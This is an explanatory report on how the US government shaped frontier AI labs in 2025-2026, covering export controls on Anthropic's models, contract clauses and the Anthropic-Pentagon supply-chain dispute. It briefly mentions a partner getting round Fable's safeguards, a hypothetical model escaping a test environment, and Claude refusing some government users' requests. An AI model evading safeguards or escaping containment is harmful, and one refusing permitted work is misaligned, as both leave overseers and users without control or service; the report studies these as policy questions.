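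Anthropic received such a letter on 12 June 2026. It covered Fable 5, a model for general release, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions for specialised users. Commerce told the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government gave no specific details of its security concern.

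David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's account, which was that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. Anthropic said that the flaw was narrow and that other public models shared it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the government's action the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model and thought its legal basis at least plausible.

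Export controls are hard to apply to model access because ordinary users never receive the weights, which are the most obvious "technology" to control. They send a question and get an answer. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Commerce had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and had said that potential access to technology does not release it. Commerce's best reply is that a rival can train its own model on a large number of another model's answers, a process called distillation. But the rules do not treat handing over a program's machine-readable code as a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original source code from it.

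Commerce also used a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, to justify an order that covered every foreign national. A court might never decide whether that was lawful. The Export Control Reform Act excludes the usual judicial review of agency decisions, so a challenger must show that the department exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. House members from both parties had already written to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as Tech Jack Solutions reported, but they could not reverse the order. Commerce lifted it on 30 June, which may have left the court with little to decide.

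Anthropic had to make commitments to get the restrictions on its models lifted. Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reported that the company would also report malicious activity and that the Commerce Department reserved the right to restore the licence requirement. An 18-day restriction on two models therefore gave the department continuing influence over future ones. The terms were in a letter to one company, and other developers could not comment on them or rely on them.

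### Public computers and secure facilities

An agency can also offer something a laboratory wants, such as time on a public supercomputer, in return for safety tests, security measures or a share of the results. This gives it the most influence over universities and start-ups. A company with its own data centres can turn down the offer, and Hatheway (2026) noted in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that private owners hold nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

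Classified work gives the government more leverage, because a company needs official approval of its buildings, computers and staff to do it. Security clearances normally require US citizenship, so the rules also determine which researchers may work on a model. A company that loses its approval has little chance in court, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that judges should generally leave clearance decisions to the executive branch.

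### Public stakes in AI companies

In August 2025, the US government took nearly 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel by converting $11.1 billion of public funding into shares. It took no board seats, according to Thubron's *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*. In June 2026, Trump said he was considering ways to give the public a stake in AI companies too.

OpenAI's executives suggested that the leading American companies each put 5 per cent of their shares into a public fund. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Floats Giving 5% Stake To Government Amid IPO Race*, they based the idea on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a dividend from oil revenue. OpenAI's share would have been worth about $42.6 billion. An owner of 5 per cent can vote at shareholder meetings but cannot order or stop a training run.

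Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger transfer, in which big AI companies would give the government board seats and half their shares. The public directors could have a real say in what a laboratory builds. CNA's *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* describes the plan as a use of the tax system, similar to two law professors' proposal for a tax paid in stock. Even the 5 per cent scheme would probably need an act of Congress, according to Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake*. As of July, the administration had not discussed a stake with Anthropic.

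Critics object that the government would regulate companies whose profits it shared. This could distort decisions such as the Fable order. If the government had owned part of Anthropic, it would have reduced the value of its own shares by disabling the company's best models. If it had owned shares only in OpenAI, it could have profited from restricting a competitor.

### Review before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing partners, Anthropic and OpenAI. An executive order in June then created a way for developers to give the government access to a model for 30 days before release, with classified tests and protection for company secrets. As The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*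 explains, the order rejected a licensing system, so finding a problem does not give officials the power to block the model.

A government can still ask a laboratory to restrict a model. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, OpenAI complied but said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Anthropic's models were still under export controls at the time. By Sacks's account, the government had also made a request to Anthropic before imposing them, so OpenAI had good reason to wonder what would happen if it refused.

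Before the June order, Hatheway argued that such reviews lack independence because the companies under review help design them and the reviewers cannot impose consequences. She accepted that CAISI's security tests may be rigorous. But if the results are classified, outsiders cannot tell whether officials ignored a serious warning or exaggerated a minor one.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

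On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it morally binding. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, the companies promised internal controls on their models' abilities, internal teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to supervise the teams.

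The administration met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. By the end of the year, each company is to form a team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These dates make missed promises easier to notice, but the White House named no penalty for them and did not say that the auditors' findings would be public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, might bring a deception case against a company that falsely claimed to comply.

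The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a member of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and his job includes planning for threats that AI makes possible. Other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the group reports to the President and his chief of staff, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent are also members. No report by the Force was publicly known by early December.

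The Force has no known power to give companies orders, but its members run agencies that do. The Justice Department has set up a separate task force to coordinate its AI cases and serve as the main contact with Clayton's group. Prosecutors may have to notify this task force before they seek charges, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. That could prevent conflicting cases. The arrangement also puts the officials who coordinate prosecutions in regular contact with a White House group that wants the same companies to cooperate.

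### Is this soft nationalization?

In 2024, the AI governance researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predicted that the US government would gradually take control of frontier laboratories without buying or seizing them, a process they called "soft nationalization". They expected officials to adopt measures such as reporting duties, inspections, limits on customers, board seats and approval of large training runs as national security concerns grew. They thought full ownership would be a last resort, because these measures could achieve most of the same aims, while ownership would be expensive, invite lawsuits and weaken the competition that had put American companies ahead.

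The first year of Trump's second term fit the prediction poorly. His administration dropped Biden's reporting duty and, in May 2025, rescinded an export rule that would have covered model weights. The events of 2026 fit much better. The Fable order, the limited release of GPT-5.6, the Accord and the Force all came within five months. The Cairo Review concludes that soft nationalization is already under way and will advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. It also warns that customers who fear sudden intervention from Washington may turn to open models, particularly Chinese ones.

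The thesis is hard to disprove because its list of measures is so long that almost any regulation counts as a step. A stricter test is whether the government controls the training itself, and none of the public interventions of 2026 gave it that control. Officials restricted who could use finished models, while the companies continued to decide what to train. Cheng and Katzke were right that ownership would not change soon, but there is still little evidence of government control over development itself.

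### The limits on seizure

In April 1952, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had earlier declined to give presidents that power in labour disputes. Courts still use the test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which says a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its will.

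No current statute plainly authorises a president to seize an AI company. Congress let the Defense Production Act's title on requisitioning property lapse. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 allows the seizure or shutdown of electronic devices in a national emergency, possibly including servers, though Bullock and colleagues thought its use for AI unlikely. *Youngstown* is less of an obstacle to export controls and priority orders because Congress has delegated those powers. The argument there is about how far they extend.

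A lawful seizure would still require compensation under the Fifth Amendment, normally at market value. Anthropic's latest funding round before the Fable order valued it at $965 billion. The amount would be harder to calculate if officials copied the model weights and left the company running. The Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), so Anthropic could claim for the value it lost when it no longer had exclusive control of the weights. It would have a weaker claim over an order like the one in June, which limited its customers for a few weeks and left it in possession of everything it owned. The compensation requirement would not prevent a seizure that Congress had authorised.

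### Pressure without an order

All these limits depend on the government having done something a court can examine. A company can normally sue a federal agency only over a final decision with legal consequences. The Fable letter probably qualified, and it drew a lawsuit within 11 days, even though the Export Control Reform Act narrowed the grounds for suing. The request about GPT-5.6 imposed no legal duty, so if OpenAI had sued, the government could have answered that the company was free to refuse.

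The First Amendment offers one way around this. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association pursue its claim that a New York regulator had coerced insurers into dropping the group because of its views. A developer would have to show that there was a threat and that it was aimed at speech. Customers would have even more trouble. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided the same year, social media users who blamed federal pressure for the removal of their posts lost because they could not tie their injuries to particular officials' requests. A business that could not get GPT-5.6 would have to prove that OpenAI would have supplied it without the government's pressure.

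The company is best placed to sue, but it also has the most to lose by suing, because it may need export licences, building permits and federal contracts from the same administration. A quiet compromise is therefore often less risky, and it may improve safety, as when a company fixes a dangerous flaw before release. But an official could use the same private conversation to ask for weaker safeguards or a faster launch, and neither side would have a reason to reveal it. An inspector general could question the official, but only if somebody knew to ask. The Freedom of Information Act may not help either, because it covers only existing records and a telephone call to a chief executive may not leave any.

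## What does a development contract control, and who checks it?

A development contract puts the government's demands in writing, so it leaves better evidence than a phone call to a chief executive. A contracting officer, who has legal authority to sign and amend the contract, acts for the agency. Most federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for purchasing. For research and prototypes, some agencies can instead use "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside most of those rules.

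### From requirement to termination

Suppose a federal agency hires a company under a FAR contract to train a model that finds weaknesses in the electricity grid. The model could be dangerous because an attacker could use the same knowledge.

The agency normally has to publish its requirement and hold an open competition, unless an exception applies, such as urgency or having only one capable supplier. A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. A prompt protest usually suspends the contract for up to 100 days while GAO decides. Outsiders can see the notice, the winner's name and often GAO's decision. With so few frontier developers, though, there may be little competition, and low prices can reduce it further. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, arranged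 access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools for $1 per agency. Edwards (2025), in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, warned that such deals could leave the government dependent on the two companies.

The statement of work sets out what the company must do. The agency can ask for almost anything lawful that it is willing to pay for, including a say over the training data or approval of the training plan. If it leaves something out, it will probably have to pay extra to add it later. Outsiders can often read a draft of the statement in the published solicitation. To get the signed version, they usually have to file a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) request with the agency, which can black out trade secrets. They cannot use FOIA to get it from the company, because the act does not cover private businesses.

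The contract also sets the tests that the model must pass before the agency accepts it. After acceptance, the usual FAR inspection clause allows the agency to reject the work only for hidden defects, fraud or gross mistakes amounting to fraud. If the grid model turned out a month later to write working attack plans, the agency could call that a hidden defect, but it would still have to show that the model broke a requirement in the contract. The public rarely sees the test results.

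Rights in the weights depend largely on who paid for the work. Under the Pentagon's supplement to the FAR, the government normally gets unlimited rights in noncommercial software that it funded entirely, so it can use, alter and share it, though the company keeps the copyright. If both sides paid, the government's rights usually cover only government purposes for the first five years. For commercial software, the government generally takes the company's ordinary licence. None of these rules mentions model weights, and lawyers could classify them as software or as data, so the contract should name the weights explicitly. It should also require the company to deliver them, because an agency needs a copy to use its right to alter them.

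The agency can also demand secure buildings, vetted staff and prompt reports of any breach. Outsiders usually hear about these arrangements only if they fail badly.

Audit access depends on how the agency pays. If it reimburses the company's costs, auditors can check the hours worked and the computing bills. They have much less access under a fixed-price contract for a commercial product. In either case the audit is financial, so an auditor can confirm that the company spent $10 million on safety tests without knowing whether the tests were any good. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly submits false claims for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. An employee can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. These cases begin under seal, and most audit reports never become public.

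Under many FAR contracts, the agency's contracting officer can order changes partway through, within the general scope of the work, and the company must comply and negotiate the price afterwards. Contracts for commercial products normally require both sides to agree to any change. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that a company in a dispute usually has to keep working and claim money later under the Contract Disputes Act. Public spending records may show that a contract was amended and what the amendment cost, but they seldom include its text.

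Finally, the government can terminate the contract without alleging any fault, if it pays for the work done and reasonable closing costs. If the company has defaulted, it may have to cover the extra cost of a replacement. The company can keep its copy of the weights after termination unless the contract requires it to hand them over or delete them. Outsiders may learn little about the termination beyond an entry in a database.

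Some of these rules may soon change. In June 2026, the FAR Council proposed four new rules on subjects including competition, planning, termination and protests, according to Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations*.

### What an other transaction agreement leaves out

In 1958 Congress gave NASA the power to make these agreements, and later extended it to the Pentagon, partly to attract companies that would not accept the standard rules. A Pentagon prototype agreement normally needs a significant participant that is new to defence contracting, participants that are all small or new businesses, or a private contribution of at least a third of the cost. A senior official can approve an exception.

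| Safeguard | FAR contract | Other transaction agreement for a prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Bid protests | Losing bidders can go to GAO or the Court of Federal Claims | GAO reviews only whether the agency could lawfully use this kind of agreement; judges on the court disagree about their own powers |
| Cost audits | Accounting standards and certified cost data for many noncommercial contracts | Neither applies automatically; agreements above $5 million must generally give GAO access to records |
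| Standard clauses | The FAR supplies terms on inspection, changes, default and termination | The parties negotiate their own |
| Disputes | The Contract Disputes Act sets the procedure | The agreement sets the procedure |
| Public notice | The agency must generally advertise the work and announce the award | No FAR duty to advertise; the agency can withhold proposals from FOIA requests for five years |

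The agency should still hold a competition where practicable. If it does and the prototype succeeds, the agency can move to full production with the same company without another competition. The remaining protest right can be used to challenge that move. In 2018, GAO upheld Oracle's protest against a production agreement with the cloud company REAN because the original prototype agreement had not provided for a production phase and the prototype was unfinished.

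The False Claims Act applies to both FAR contracts and other transaction agreements, since it covers claims for federal money. In an other transaction agreement, an agency can also negotiate stronger safety terms than the FAR contains, and the FAR has few terms written for frontier AI. But a FAR contract includes the standard clauses even if the official handling it is inattentive, and courts can read some missing mandatory clauses into the text. Under an other transaction agreement, the government may lack a right because nobody thought to request it.

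### The Pentagon's 2025 agreements

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made four frontier AI agreements in 2025, each worth up to $200 million, with OpenAI in June and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. OpenAI's and Anthropic's were "other transaction agreements" for prototypes. The stated aim was to try out frontier AI in military and administrative work, including AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks.

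A ceiling is the most that the department may spend. When it signed with OpenAI, it committed only about $2 million. The four agreements could together have cost $800 million, but the law then required notice to Congress only when a single prototype agreement was expected to exceed $500 million. The department announced the suppliers, the ceilings and the general purpose, but not what tests the prototypes had to pass or who would have rights in any adapted weights. Nothing in the announcements suggests that the department directed the training of the companies' main models, so these agreements are closer to buying access or paying for adaptation than to commissioning a new model.

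In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's contracts for AI services include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. His memo also told the department to use models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. As Tillipman reads it, this could cover a model's built-in refusals as well as the contract terms. (The resulting dispute with Anthropic is the subject of the next section.)

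### The General Services Administration's clause

GSA proposed something similar for civilian agencies in March 2026. Its draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It would have barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's own discretionary policies, but would not have required the supplier to retrain the model or alter its weights. A supplier might therefore have had to switch off a separate filter but could have kept a refusal trained into the model. The advocacy group ARI objected to the licence in its *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), writing that an "any lawful use" standard "may sound reasonable" but raised grave concerns.

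According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA's second draft, issued in June, narrowed the licence to the purposes and scope of work in each contract and stated that suppliers did not have to disclose model weights or trade secrets. GSA issued the final clause on 28 September. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) lists three changes to the June draft's intellectual-property terms, and they mostly favour contractors, so the earlier, broader licence does not appear to have returned. The final clause still overrides a supplier's conflicting commercial terms, so it could override a usage restriction that appears only in the supplier's ordinary terms of service.

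The clause took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", which lets GSA depart from its own regulations before it completes formal rulemaking. It applies to GSA procurements in which a large language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of it. It would not have covered the Pentagon's own agreements of 2025. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, GSA also planned to add the clause in November to its Schedule contracts, which are standing agreements that many agencies order from.

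The most useful terms for an overseer concern testing and notice. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reported that the government can run its own automated tests for safety, bias and truthfulness, and can suspend its use of a model "at any time". The supplier has seven days to report a material change that significantly weakens the model's safeguards. According to The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), it must normally give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model, and must report within 72 hours any security incident that may affect government data. For an agent that works in several steps, the supplier must also provide a summary of the steps the system recorded. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* notes that the supplier need not explain the model's internal reasoning.

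These terms suit buying or adapting a model much better than training a new one. The right to suspend use does not stop a training run. The incident rule protects government data, so it might not apply if a model escaped from a test environment and attacked another company. The government owns "custom developments" made specifically for it, while the supplier keeps the underlying model. When the contract ends, the supplier must delete the custom material, including weights adjusted for the agency, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. An agency that wants to keep using an adapted model must therefore arrange to receive a copy of it, and a continuing licence to the base model, before the contract ends.

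The testing right also has critics. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported tests for bias but said she did not know what GSA meant by "unsolicited ideological content", which the government may also test for. An official could use a term this vague to reject a model for political reasons. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause left some room for that kind of pressure, though less than the drafts did.

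### Three safety clauses, and who would enforce them

The agency commissioning the grid model would need terms of its own. It could name an independent evaluator, such as CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and write these three clauses:

1. *Test results.* "At least 30 days before each delivery, the Company shall give the Contracting Officer and the Evaluator the complete results of every test in Attachment A, including failed and abandoned tests, and enough access to repeat them. The agency shall not accept the model before the Evaluator has reported in writing."
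2. *Right to halt training.* "The Contracting Officer or the Evaluator may order the Company in writing to stop training. The Company shall stop within 12 hours, preserve the current weights and logs, and resume only with written permission from both. The agency shall pay the reasonable costs of the delay."
3. *Notice of incidents.* "The Company shall notify the Contracting Officer, the Evaluator and the agency's inspector general within 72 hours of discovering a theft of weights, a model's escape from a test environment, or a result above a danger threshold in Attachment A."

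The 72-hour deadline matches GSA's. The right to halt work extends the FAR's standard stop-work clause, under which a contracting officer can halt work for up to 90 days, with compensation for the company.

These clauses should work well if the company is careless and the agency is cautious, because the agency can withhold acceptance, stop the run or terminate for default. But the agency may be reluctant to use these powers if the head of the programme has promised a working model by the end of the year, even if an early version has just produced a usable plan for blacking out a city.

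The contracting officer could then agree with the company to drop the evaluator's report from the testing clause. The company would have no reason to object, since it would be paid sooner. The evaluator could complain but could not sue, because it is not a party to the contract. A whistleblower might have a strong case under the False Claims Act if the company had faked its results, but a much weaker one if it had openly skipped the tests and the agency had paid anyway. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that if the government pays despite actual knowledge that a requirement was violated, this is strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

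The right to halt training is weak for a different reason, because nobody has to use it. The contracting officer may report to managers who want the model quickly, and the agency pays for every day of delay. Giving the evaluator its own power to stop the run helps, but the agency and the company could later amend the contract to remove that power. Under either arrangement, a company that paused the run without the agency's agreement could be in default, so the contract should also say that a pause after a dangerous result is not a breach.

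Notice of incidents is the hardest of the three for the programme head to suppress, because the company sends it directly to the inspector general. An inspector general can investigate and tell Congress, but cannot halt the training. The parties could remove the inspector general from the clause too, though the amendment would leave a record. A company could also delay notice by disputing when it "discovered" the problem.

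An agency can make all three clauses harder to drop by putting them in a regulation that individual contracting officers cannot waive. The agency's leaders could still change the regulation. If the leaders themselves want to move faster, only Congress can require them to keep the clauses.

### Can a contract carry policy on surveillance and weapons?

Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, argued on the legal website Lawfare in March 2026 that contracts cannot replace legislation. She calls the current approach "regulation by contract". Unlike a statute, which is debated in public, a contract binds only the parties who signed it, and they can amend it in private. People whom the military might watch or target have no part in negotiating it.

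Tillipman's main example is the agreement that OpenAI reached with the Pentagon in February 2026, after a few days of talks. OpenAI did not disclose whether it was a FAR contract or an other transaction agreement, so outsiders could not tell which remedies applied. After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced new language on social media, stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance", consistent with applicable laws. Tillipman points out that the word "intentionally" might permit surveillance that arises as a by-product of another task. She also argues that the reference to applicable laws leaves the Pentagon to interpret the limit, at least at the time of use. A dispute procedure would take months or years to produce a decision, usually about money. OpenAI could terminate the agreement, but by then the use it objected to would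 already have happened.

OpenAI put more weight on technical controls. It says it supplies the model only through the cloud and can monitor use and update the filters. Tillipman accepts that these controls may be the most meaningful protection, because a filter can block a forbidden use before it happens. It is unclear what happens if a filter blocks a use that the "any lawful use" standard allows. Hegseth's memo suggests that the department would want the filter removed.

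The usual reply is that contracts are faster and more specific than statutes. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) describes contract language as a "relatively low friction" tool that needs no new AI legislation. A contract can name the exact model, the test and the deadline for a report. OpenAI and the Pentagon changed their surveillance terms within days, while Congress has spent months on the FRONTIER Act. Tillipman herself does not reject procurement rules. She proposed a test for deciding which records of the government's AI use need protection, and GSA adopted a similar one in its final clause.

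The reply is persuasive for matters such as test results, where the agency knows what it needs and the contract can describe it. It is much less persuasive for surveillance and weapons. Kim and Kesari wrote about benefits, policing and other state services, and did not claim that contracts could settle what an army may do. Speed also helps whichever party wants to loosen a restriction, since the two parties that added OpenAI's surveillance clause could also agree to remove it.

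Agencies make little use of contracts to oversee AI. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. About 77 per cent were boilerplate, 5.3 per cent dealt with transparency, including audit rights and reporting, and 2.4 per cent dealt with fairness and accountability. A separate set of more than 600 state contracts lasted seven years on average, so an agency that omits a testing clause may go without one for several generations of models.

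In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency hired Fast Enterprises to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which used algorithms to detect fraud, for roughly $50 million. The contract contained no meaningful requirement for bias tests, independent performance audits or an explanation of how the algorithms worked. Over the next two years MiDAS wrongly accused at least 34,000 people of fraud, and Kim and Kesari put its false-positive rate at 93 per cent.

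Kim and Kesari think such clauses could have exposed the errors before the damage spread. That is plausible, since checking even a small sample of accusations would have shown that most were wrong. But somebody at the agency would have had to order the check, understand the result and be willing to switch the system off. MiDAS was far simpler than a frontier model, and a trained official could review the claims it got wrong by hand. Michigan later replaced it with a Deloitte system under a ten-year contract worth about $78 million. That contract also lacked meaningful provisions for bias testing or independent audits.

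## What did the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon show?

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to accept the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms in full, and the Pentagon excluded the company's models from its work. It used supply chain risk designations, which bar a supplier's products from specified government systems or contracts. Newsmax reported that the government had never before publicly given an American company such a designation. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in San Francisco and losing in Washington.

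### From agreement to exclusion

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. Anthropic could not enforce these two limits technically or see how the Pentagon used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The limits were in force when the Pentagon made its two-year prototype agreement with Anthropic in July 2025.

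That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

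On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential.

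Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on it. Shortly afterwards, Hegseth announced on social media that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even outside defence work. He signed the formal designations on 3 March. Civilian agencies also cut off access, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which handles the classified part of the Genesis Mission, sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

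### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth used two procurement laws with similar names for the risk but different definitions of it.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on Pentagon technology purchases | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, extraction of data, or other manipulation |
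| Reach | National security systems, meaning those for intelligence, military command, weapons and similar uses | The department's covered purchases, with a possible extension to civilian agencies after a review |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome so far | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Under both laws, the Secretary had to find that exclusion was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. It challenged the Section 4713 designation directly in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, citing a special review provision. It challenged the other designation, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

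### San Francisco: punishment for speech

On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked all three measures because the government appeared to have retaliated against Anthropic for its views. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the department could still lawfully change suppliers.

On 27 August she gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. To win on free speech, the company had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for measures that would deter an ordinary person from speaking. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures anyway.

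Lin found much of the evidence in the government's own documents. The whole justification for the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who argued that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth's announcement had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". Nobody in the department had called Anthropic a supply chain risk before the dispute became public. On 4 March, two days after the memo, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

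The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin noted that the government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its model whatever the contract allowed. If so, accepting the terms would not have prevented Anthropic's exclusion. This weakens the claim that the refusal alone caused the designation, but it does not prove that Anthropic's speech did. The memo and the timing are better evidence that the speech was the cause.

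Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252. The government had dropped its claim that the company had a back door into deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Michael's memo had not explained which milder measures the department considered. Anthropic had no chance to respond before the measures took effect, which violated its right to due process. The statute also did not let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

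### Washington: a broader statute

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the case continued, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). (The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) The three judges weighed financial harm to one company against the harm of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war. They did not decide whether the designation was lawful, but they sped up the hearing.

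On 25 September the same judges upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. In their view, Anthropic manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it to refuse some tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), they accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what a supplier does. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower Section 3252, which does suggest hostile intent.

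The majority relied on instances in which Claude had refused requests from government users. It also cited a disagreement over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas concluded that the department had reasonably worried that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

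The evidence for this fear is mixed. Lin found that the best-documented refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. She also found that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operations. Anthropic cannot change a model after delivery, but it trains the models that follow. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority considered this influence over training and future updates sufficient.

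The majority also accepted that no milder measure was reasonably available, because checking each use of Claude separately would have been slow and uncertain. Hegseth could therefore choose a "clean break". Anthropic complained that the designation branded it a security threat. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the judges were sceptical, pointing out that the company's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion. They thought a chance to object after the exclusion was enough for due process, given the need to act quickly.

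On free speech, the two courts drew opposite conclusions from nearly the same events. Katsas agreed that the Constitution protected Anthropic's advocacy but found no link between it and the exclusion, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and the department had still given it a contract. The department acted only when Anthropic rejected a contract term. Lin had made a similar argument about the restrictions, which had also existed for years without causing distrust. Anthropic's final refusal was also a public statement, so the timing alone cannot show whether the refusal or the statement provoked Hegseth. The majority gave little weight to his angry post, while Lin treated it as direct evidence of his motive.

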